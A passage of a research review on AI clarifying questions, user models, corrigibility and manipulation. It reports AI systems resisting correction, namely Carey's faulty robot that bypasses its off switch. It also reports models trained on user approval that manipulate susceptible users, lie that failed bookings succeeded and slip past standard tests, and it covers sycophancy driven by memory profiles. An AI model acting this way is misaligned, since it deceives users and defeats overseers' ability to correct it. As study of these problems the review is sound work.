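The paper's text and table disagree about which of the second and third rows has the F value of 27.81 and which has 10.55. All these tests may also overstate the evidence, because the analysis seems to have treated several ratings from the same person as independent. A comparison of two robots has 9 degrees of freedom if each of the ten people counts once, but the paper reports 78.

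The second study tested more directly whether people could tell what the robot had learned. Ten new people taught the robot to sort cups onto shelves. It could learn which shelf they preferred and whether to put the cup at the front or back, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions, people rated how well it had learned each preference. With the information-gain robot, their ratings were close to the middle of the scale for all three. With the combined method, they correctly identified the choice of cup as the preference it had not learned (p < .001), so the questions did more than make the robot look competent.

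The same ten people then taught the robot to stack dishes and decided when it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With the information-gain robot, people never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve questions. With the combined method, they stopped after about six, which was still a few more than necessary.

This is the best evidence that well-chosen questions can make a robot more transparent, though it comes from ten people and tasks with only a few preferences. Participants didn't have to predict how the robot would move in a new situation. Some were unsure how to answer when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues now suspect that a robot can reveal several things with one question but should ask about only one.

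### When people misread the questions

Chao and colleagues' pilot had already shown that people don't automatically understand what a robot is asking. Nine people taught Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms, to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" made of a small circle above a large one. Simon asked seven of them questions, using gestures because it couldn't yet speak. It pointed at the shape to be replaced, looked towards a group of other shapes, and lit up its ears in the colour of the replacement it was asking for.

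Five of the seven people did not realise that these were questions about specific shapes. Some thought that red ears meant Simon was angry. The two who understood taught Simon more accurately than the other five (94% against 71%) and in less time, but two people are too few to rely on.

The researchers also asked everyone how well Simon had learned each arrangement. For all but one person, the estimates did not correlate with what Simon had actually learned. Some people thought Simon had half learned an arrangement when it had learned it perfectly. The exception, who followed every suggestion Simon made, was rightly confident that Simon had learned everything. Even he became sceptical when Simon stopped asking questions, and tested it to make sure. People cannot tell from a robot's silence alone whether it has finished learning or missed something.

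*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes a follow-up with 24 people in which Simon could speak. Each person taught it four arrangements. Simon asked no questions during the first. For the other three, it asked after every example, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invited questions. After each arrangement, people estimated what percentage of future examples Simon would classify correctly.

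Participants' estimates of how much Simon had learned were more accurate when it asked questions. When Simon was silent, they overestimated how much it had learned, which could have led them to stop teaching too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its learning and kept teaching after it had learned the arrangement, so the questions saved no significant time. One participant said the questions made it "easy to know what he knows and doesn't know", but the average estimates were less accurate than you would expect from that comment.

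The study's design also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Everyone taught the silent version first, and each version always came with the same arrangement. People may have become better at judging Simon through practice, or found some arrangements easier to judge. Simon also learned more accurately when it asked questions, which could itself explain the improvement.

A robot can leave less to interpretation by asking directly about a feature, such as whether colour matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish this kind of question from two others, asking the person to label an example and asking for a demonstration.

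### Is it the question or the explanation that helps?

A robot can also ask an ordinary question and add a sentence about what it is unsure of. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) separately tested the effects of choosing better questions and of adding such a sentence. Their robot first learned from demonstrations in which the person had paid too little attention to one feature, such as how close a coffee cup came to a laptop. An ordinary robot treats those demonstrations as accurate even where they are misleading. The improved robot discards what it learned about the neglected feature, so its questions focus on that feature.

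Twelve people each tried all four combinations of ordinary or improved questions, with or without an explanation. With an explanation, people were told which feature was being neglected and asked to focus on it. After ten questions, the robot had learned the right behaviour better with improved questions (p < .001) and with explanations (p < .001), and using both helped more than their separate effects combined (p = .002).

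When people got an explanation, they rated the purpose of the questions as clearer (p = .026) and found the questions easier to answer. But they did not significantly prefer having explanations, and one person was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, answers that considered only the named feature stopped helping after a while, because the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the rest.

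In the study with people, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so its explanations were always accurate. A robot that had to infer the neglected feature could name the wrong one. The ratings also do not show whether people could tell what the robot had learned, because the researchers did not test them on it.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this with 135 people. Each person commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map. The scouts' possible goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources, but only the commander knew how much each goal mattered. The scouts proposed routes and learned from whether the commander accepted or rejected them, so each proposal worked as a yes-or-no question. During the game, commanders used sliders to guess how important the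 scouts believed each goal was.

Yuan and colleagues divided the commanders into three groups of 45 and gave each group a different amount of explanation with every proposal. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What came with each proposal | Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the true values | Did commanders get better at judging the scouts' estimate? |
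|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.2 | No (p = .776) |
| One sentence on the main benefit | 0.4 | Yes (p = .002) |
| Benefits, costs and how the scouts' estimate was changing | 0.5 | Yes (p = .007) |

Commanders who got only the proposals were no better at judging the scouts' estimate at the end of the game than at the start. By the end, commanders who got the short explanation were more accurate than those who got only the proposals (p = .026), and those who got the full explanation were more accurate than both other groups. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups.

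Part of this difference could arise because commanders knew the true values. A commander who simply assumed that the scouts had learned those values would have seemed more perceptive in groups where the scouts had learned more. But the scouts learned about equally well with short and full explanations, and commanders still judged them more accurately with the full ones. This is not very surprising, since the full explanation described how the scouts' estimate was changing, which is close to what the sliders measured.

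The game had no group in which the scouts asked nothing, so it can't show that the proposals were useless. Unlike Habibian and colleagues' robot, the scouts also didn't choose their proposals to reveal what they had learned. But the results do show that people can answer a robot's questions throughout a task, and teach it something, without getting any better at telling what it has learned.

### Feeling understood is not the same as predicting correctly

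In the burger kitchen study, people felt better understood when the agent had a theory-of-mind module, but the team scored no higher. The students in Grover's warehouse study found the intent of the questions fairly clear, but nobody asked them what the software had concluded from their answers.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how people felt and behaved when a language-model assistant asked them clarifying questions. The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and half saw it straight away. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance to control the mistakes. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke a single requirement.

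| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Recommendations with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The greater acceptance was partly reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better after the questions. But people mainly became more willing to accept recommendations, good or bad. They became only slightly better at telling the two apart, with a score on the signal-detection measure *d*′ of about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them.

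People who had answered questions also accepted more recommendations when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned another topic (43%, p = .019). In the smart-lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install. The mistake was in the delivery time, which was two weeks when the deadline was one.

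This is almost the reverse of what happened with the robot arms. When a robot kept varying the height in its questions, people concluded that it was unsure about height. But once an assistant had asked about installation and got an answer, people seem to have treated everything about installation as settled. They were right that the assistant had taken in their preference, but wrong if they assumed it had also checked the deadline. Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that people scrutinize a paragraph less when it matches their stated preference, because it looks well considered. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

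The participants judged recommendations but did not predict what the assistant would do next, so the study does not directly measure transparency. None of the studies described here tests whether a language model's clarifying questions help people predict its behaviour, but researchers have run such tests with other kinds of help. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests whether people who write instructions for a chatbot can better predict its behaviour if they see a chart of its predicted personality before talking to it.

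In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

That result also limits what the scout game can show about language models. The scouts' explanations came from the values the scouts used to plan, whereas a language model's account of itself is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. If an assistant told Sam that it was unsure only about which box to move, Sam would need to know whether that statement was reliable before using it to predict anything.

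People might also need to understand an AI's state to teach it well. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people steered a learning system towards better results, but that system displayed all the important parts of its internal state. The paper asks whether people could still work out the state of a system that did not display it, or whose beliefs were hard to visualise. Sam would face this problem if an assistant's next question were the only visible sign of what it had learned.

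## Does asking questions make an AI easier to correct?

Suppose Sam misunderstood a question about the arm, and Squeaky's software inferred that Sam doesn't know the arm rule, so it now adds a warning to every order. To correct it, Sam has to notice what the software got wrong, then give the right answer in a form the software can use. The software then has to change its estimate and drop the warnings.

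A question helps Sam most with expressing a correction, because it identifies the point at issue and gives Sam an obvious way to reply. Without a question, people often leave out the fact an AI needs, as many did when correcting plans in Tang and colleagues' study. But a question also narrows the reply. If the problem is that Sam thinks the wheels must be locked, a yes-or-no question about the arm gives Sam no opening to say so.

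Questions can also reveal information that ordinary behaviour cannot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to how confident an AI becomes about a person's goal when it infers that goal only from sensible actions. If Sam wants a box from room B, the only sensible order may be "move to room B". If Sam just wants Squeaky out of the way, "move to room B" and "move to room C" may be equally sensible. If the software starts out treating the two goals as equally likely, the order "move to room B" can raise the probability of the first to only two thirds, however sensibly Sam gives orders. Asking "do you want a box from there?" could reveal which goal Sam has.

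Noticing a mistake is harder, because an AI asks about what it is unsure of, and it may be confident in its worst mistakes. If Sam's misunderstanding affected three answers in a row and the software treated them as independent, it would assign a 98.5% probability to its false conclusion. Only 0.11 bits of uncertainty would remain, so it would probably ask about something else next. A robot can choose questions that reveal what it has learned, but most systems don't. Questions can even make people less watchful, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' study of shopping recommendations.

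Asking a question doesn't guarantee that an AI will use the answer well. It can misread the answer, give it too little weight or have no way to represent it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an extreme and so far theoretical case, in which a system that modifies itself to do well on a narrow measure may discard concepts it doesn't need for that measure, such as consent. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise.

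No published experiment appears to compare all three steps with and without questions. Zheng and colleagues compared only whether people accepted the assistant's mistakes. They wrote its recommendations in advance, so it could not act on a correction. The closest comparison comes from educational software.

### Learner models that students can open

Tutoring software usually hides its estimate of what a student knows. An open learner model shows it to the student, as Bull and Kay (2013) explain in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*. Some versions only display the estimate. Others let students edit it directly, change it by answering test questions, or argue with the software about it. The aims are to make the estimate more accurate and get students to reflect on what they know.

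In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) tested two versions of a program with 25 children aged 10 and 11. For each of six science topics, the software showed the child's own confidence rating and its estimate of the child's knowledge. One group could look at the ratings, answer test questions and change their confidence ratings. The other group also had a chatbot that pointed out when the two ratings disagreed and offered to explain the difference, discuss it or set more questions. The table shows average results after two sessions.

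| Measure | Ratings only | Ratings and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of topics in disagreement (out of 6) | 1.5 | 3.15 |
| Fall in the total gap between ratings, in levels (out of 18) | 2.08 | 4.77 |
| Test questions answered | 51.1 | 35.2 |

The chatbot group came closer to agreeing with the software even though they answered fewer test questions. The reported p-values (below .025 for both falls) seem to come from one-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the difference in topics would be only just significant, with a p-value of about .049.

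The study measured agreement, though, which the children could reach by giving in. They could change only their own ratings, and the first option in the chatbot's message was to adopt the software's view. Kerly and Bull wanted to improve the children's self-assessment, so they used the software's estimate as the standard. To study how people correct an AI, researchers would need to know when the software was wrong. Both groups also answered test questions, so the study doesn't show what happens without them.

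One conversation does show how a child could move the software. A child had rated their knowledge of evaporation as moderate, but the software rated it low because three of four answers had been wrong. The child asked for more questions, got two right, and the software raised its estimate to good. After each answer, it used this rule:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × result

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets how much the latest answer counts. If *α* were 0.3, two correct answers would raise a score of 0.2 to 0.44 and then 0.61, which falls in the "good" range. The software bases its estimate on the child's answers, so a child can't change it just by insisting that they know about evaporation.

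*Accuracy of a learner's edits to their learner model* (Britland, 2010) tested correction more directly by inserting errors into students' learner models without telling them. Most participants correctly edited the misconceptions falsely attributed to them, but none correctly edited the false statements about their knowledge. Letting people open and edit a model therefore doesn't guarantee that they will correct it.

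If the software wrongly noted that Sam knew the arm must be in before a move, Sam would learn the rule by reading the note, and the note would become true before Sam could correct it.

*Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of open learner models at universities.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's picture of its user

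A language model may have no written user model that people can inspect. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the network's activity to estimate the probability that the user belongs to a particular group.

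A second set of probes was used to change the chatbot's picture of the user. The system replaces the network's activity *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is the direction associated with a group and *N* is the strength of the change. When the researchers made the chatbot treat the same user as belonging to contrasting groups, GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which group in 93% to 100% of test questions. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

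The TalkTuner dashboard displays the chatbot's estimates of the user beside the conversation and lets the user override them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), so women had more to correct.

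The dashboard helped some people notice the chatbot's mistakes about them, which they might otherwise have put down to bad advice. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw on the dashboard that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses, often by changing a setting to see what happened. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and trusted the chatbot less as a result.

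Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7) and use the controls (6.00). But Chen and colleagues did not measure what share of the mistakes people found or fixed, and no version of the chatbot asked people about themselves. The participants were also highly educated, and the dashboard covered facts that people already know about themselves. Sam would find it harder to check an entry about what Sam believes about a machine.

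A dashboard has a clear advantage over questions because it also shows estimates the AI is sure of. A chatbot that was confident the man was a woman would have had no reason to ask. But people have to keep looking at the dashboard, and five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred. Showing people more also doesn't necessarily lead them to make more changes. In the *Neural Transparency* study, people who saw a chart of their chatbot's predicted personality wrote an average of 1.64 versions of its instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who did not (p = .783).

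### Setting a preference or answering questions about it

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared letting people control a chatbot directly with having it ask them questions. These chatbots also added a direction to the network's activity, here for preferences such as budget or luxury. Fourteen people each used four versions to plan things like gifts and restaurant visits. The table shows how closely the replies matched the preferences people had stated beforehand.

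| How the chatbot got the preference | Correlation with the person's preference |
|---|---|
| The person chose between pairs of replies before the conversation | 0.59 |
| The person moved a slider | 0.46 |
| The chatbot inferred it from the person's messages | 0.26 (p = .06) |
| The person put it in the prompt | 0.11 (p = .52) |

Questions did best on this measure, though the slider settings themselves were closest to people's stated preferences. The p-values seem to have been calculated as if each reply were independent, even though all the replies came from the same 14 people. Neither satisfaction nor the feeling of control differed significantly between prompting and any other version.

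A person can correct a chatbot's replies without correcting its user model. One person's choices between replies wrongly set the chatbot strongly towards budget gifts. The person kept asking for more luxurious ones, such as "reputable or designer options", which moved the replies in the right direction. But that version of the chatbot fixed its setting before the conversation began, so the mistaken estimate stayed in place.

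*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that users of commercial chatbots can read and delete stored memories about themselves, but that an AI can also infer things they never stated. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people did not know they could manage these memories, and inferred information was perhaps the hardest kind to manage. A profile written in plain language could make this easier. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studies recommendation systems that describe a user's tastes this way, so that the user can delete a dislike the system wrongly inferred. The paper mainly examines how well these profiles predict what people like, so it doesn't show how often people find the errors.

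### Why an uncertain AI gains by letting people stop it

All these controls work only if the AI accepts correction. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction even when its goals give it a reason to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition of this kind from Soares and colleagues (2015). For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

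In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that uncertainty about what a person wants can remove this reason. In their game, a robot can take an action at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action is. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance picks the action's value before the game starts.

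The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is:

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

- *U* is the value of the action to the person, and switching off is worth 0.
- *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action with that value.
- E means the average over everything the robot considers possible.

If the person never makes a mistake, they allow good actions and stop bad ones, so waiting can't be worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Waiting is therefore a way of asking permission and following the answer. The robot would gain nothing from an off switch that only lightning could trigger, because lightning doesn't depend on whether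 the action is good.

### How learning can remove the reason to wait

People make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the person misjudges which it is 5% of the time. If the AI is 60% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers, it gains 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7 from good actions the person allows and loses 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.2 from bad ones the person allows by mistake. Deferring is worth 5.7 − 0.2 = 5.5.

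| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the AI does better by acting, because the person is now more likely to block a good action than to catch a bad one. If *p* is the AI's confidence and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better only while *p* is below 1 − *e*, the person's accuracy, so the AI defers until its confidence exceeds that accuracy.

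Successful questioning raises that confidence. The students in Grover's study gave the expected answer about 80% of the time. If Sam judged actions with the same accuracy, the limit would be 80%. One favourable answer would raise the software's confidence from 50% to exactly that limit, and a second would raise it to 94%. If Sam then objected, the software's confidence would fall back to 80%, and it would still expect to do better by going ahead than by stopping.

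Acting without deferring isn't a fault if the AI's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is unjustified confidence. If an AI is 99% confident about actions that are good only 60% of the time, it acts at once and gets an average payoff of 2, whereas deferring would have given it 5.5.

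For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(*C*)

Here *π*′(*U*) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from a well-informed decision, and the second is the loss it would take if the decision were random. Informative answers shrink *σ*², which reduces the gain.

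Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out a limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information, such as answers to its questions, might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

These results apply to a system that calculates expected values from an explicit belief about what people want. A language model may not work this way, so it might not let a user stop it even when it is unsure what the user wants.

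### Asking while the work is under way

An AI that asks all its questions before it starts work may then act with too much confidence and have no chance to ask more. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue that learning and acting should not be separate phases. They use assistance games, in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward, but the assistant is at first uncertain what that reward is (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). The off-switch game is a small example.

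In Shah and colleagues' simulated kitchens, an assistant asks better questions because it can ask them while it works. If it doesn't know which pie the person wants, it can make the dough first, since every pie needs dough, and ask about the filling when the person is available. It can also wait to see whether a question is relevant, asking how to dispose of wormy apples only if some apples turn out to have worms. An assistant that had to ask everything beforehand would either ask many useless questions or miss the one that mattered.

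Planning and learning together lets people correct an assistant while it works, when a mistaken assumption is easier to see. Sam might not notice anything wrong with a list of questions before a shift, but would notice if Squeaky started towards the wrong room. The kitchens were simple demonstrations without human users, and they did not test whether people caught more errors. An assistant that learns as it works can also still become confident enough to stop asking, which is the limit in the table.

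### Keeping a confident AI correctable

Designers could keep the AI easier to correct by capping its confidence. In the example with a 5% error rate, an AI capped at 90% confidence would always defer, because even at the cap it would value acting at 8 and deferring at 8.5. The cap would have to be lower for a less accurate person, below 80% for one who is right 80% of the time. But an underconfident AI may defer so often that it gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

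Uncertainty is easier to defend if it reflects something real, such as the chance that people change their minds. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a good action becomes bad for the person, or the reverse. An AI that was 99% confident an action was good would fall below 95% on the fifth day and start deferring again, without an artificial cap on its confidence.

Another reply is that the AI should allow for its whole user model being wrong. Suppose it would be 99% confident if the model were right and 50% confident if the model were useless, and it gives a 10% probability to the model being useless. Its overall confidence is then 94.1%. Acting is worth 8.82 and deferring is worth 8.91, so it defers by a small margin.

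Asking questions makes an AI easier to correct only if the AI's doubt covers the mistake it has actually made. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game where the AI's doubt can miss the mistake. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value, so the faulty robot takes the risk whatever the person recommends.

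Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a higher expected payoff from carrying on than from obeying. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the person's average payoff across all games by 2.5. The other 95% can raise that average by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

Asking a question would not help either. If the faulty robot asked which case it was in and the person truthfully said it was the harmful one, the robot would raise its estimate of the action's value from an average of 28 to 54. It would interpret the answer correctly but favor the harmful action more strongly. Carey argues that, to be safe, such a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to calculate in practice.

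He therefore considers a fixed rule that the robot stops on command, whatever it calculates. The person can then recommend the safe action and afterwards order the robot to shut down. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The rule is worth having even though it sometimes overrides an AI that is right. In the earlier example, always deferring loses 0.4 when a confidence of 99% is accurate, but gains 3.5 when the true figure is 60%. It produces a net gain if more than about a tenth of the AI's 99% judgements are that overconfident.

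But a fixed rule governs only what the robot does once it receives the order. If the faulty robot can take a route on which the off switch doesn't work, it does so, and the average loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because even a working robot then shuts itself down. Utility indifference, a subtler design, makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to the reward the robot expected from carrying on. In Carey's game, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, and fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another design, in which the system acts as if nobody will ever switch it off or modify it. Such a system has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working.

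For a warehouse robot, the simplest fixed rule is a stop button that cuts power to the motors regardless of the software's estimate of Sam. Carey likewise argues for relying on one small, verified part instead of an entire model of what people value. The button would protect Sam from a bad move, but it wouldn't correct the false belief about the arm rule. The robot would start the next shift with the same warnings until Sam found that belief and had a way to change it.

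## Can questions and user models work against the user?

Suppose Squeaky's software has learned, correctly, that Sam doesn't know the arm rule. It can then warn Sam before an order that would topple Squeaky. It can also predict that Sam will see nothing wrong with a plan in which Squeaky drives with its arm out, and will approve it. If the software earns a reward whenever Sam approves a plan, it may earn more by proposing that plan than by explaining the problem.

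An AI that helps people has to predict how they will respond, and the knowledge it uses to do this also lets it predict what will please or persuade them. Its training and instructions determine which prediction it acts on. Better questions make the user model more accurate, but they don't change what the AI uses it for.

### Does knowing the user make a language model more agreeable?

Sycophancy in a language model means excessive agreement or flattery. Jain, Park and colleagues studied it using real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if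 it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

The models answered without any context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
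| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Knowledge of the student may not explain all of the rise in sycophancy. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which could have made the models more agreeable. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations also raised sycophancy in three models, by 5 to 15 points. But knowledge did matter when two of the models explained political topics, because their explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had inferred those views accurately.

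In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the model should have challenged the user's claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. This is better evidence that the match between profile and user matters. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a profile doesn't have to make a model much more agreeable.

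The AI's role also seems to matter. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had a language model compare replies written with and without a description of an invented user. When nine models gave personal advice, the personalised reply was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The models apparently used the user's traits as grounds for suggesting a different diagnosis. But in debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. In a further test with one model, basic facts such as age and gender were enough to produce this effect.

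### When a memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

A stored user model can also cause harm by leaving things out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

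When GPT-5.2 was given the whole conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without context. When it was given notes from a memory system instead, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Mem0, the system with the highest rate, mostly kept what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. In a separate test, having the assistant push back hardly helped, and the rate with Mem0 was still 42.1%. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction and so stated it in their own words.

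Software that questions Sam would need to avoid this mistake. "Sam thinks Squeaky can drive with its arm out" is a useful entry in Mᴴᵣ, the software's estimate of Sam's model, but it is dangerous if a later session treats it as evidence that Squeaky can do this.

### Wrong guesses about who the user is

Language models also infer traits that users haven't stated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested three models on 13 demographic groups. When users gave no information about themselves but raised topics that fitted a stereotype, the models' internal activity shifted towards the stereotyped group, particularly for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. So asking people who they are doesn't guarantee that a model will use the answer.

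Accurate guesses can also be a problem, because a person can refuse to answer a question about politics but can't easily refuse an inference they don't know about. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 inferred students' political views from two weeks of ordinary queries. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions of their views as accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

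### Training on approval

Training can reward a model for exploiting what it knows about people, even if the model has no bad intentions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users approved of encouragement and the rest of sound advice.

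Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

Even a few users who approve only of encouragement give a model a reason to treat them differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, which earns 98 approvals, whereas encouraging everyone earns 2. If it can tell them apart, it can earn all 100 by encouraging only those 2 users.

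Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little, though the model looked better on standard tests.
- They used another language model to filter out harmful conversations. This often helped, but it backfired with an assistant that had learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded. The assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

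Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users, because it behaved normally with almost everyone. The researchers designed the user feedback themselves and involved no real users, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but not how often it does. Some training rewards give a model less to exploit. CollabLLM's, for example, depended partly on the quality of the finished work.

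### Can a question create its own answer?

People form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. Sam may never have considered whether small boxes should go first. If the software asks, "Should I clear the small boxes first, to free up the floor?", Sam may say yes. Sam might equally say yes if it asked about moving the large boxes first while the aisle is empty. Either way, the software would record a preference that its own question had helped to create.

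Psychologists have long studied such effects in surveys, but there seems to be no study of how often an AI's questions cause them. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared collections of human ratings that companies use to train language models. When a user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the people, examples and instructions all differed, but it does show that a measured preference depends partly on the method used to measure it.

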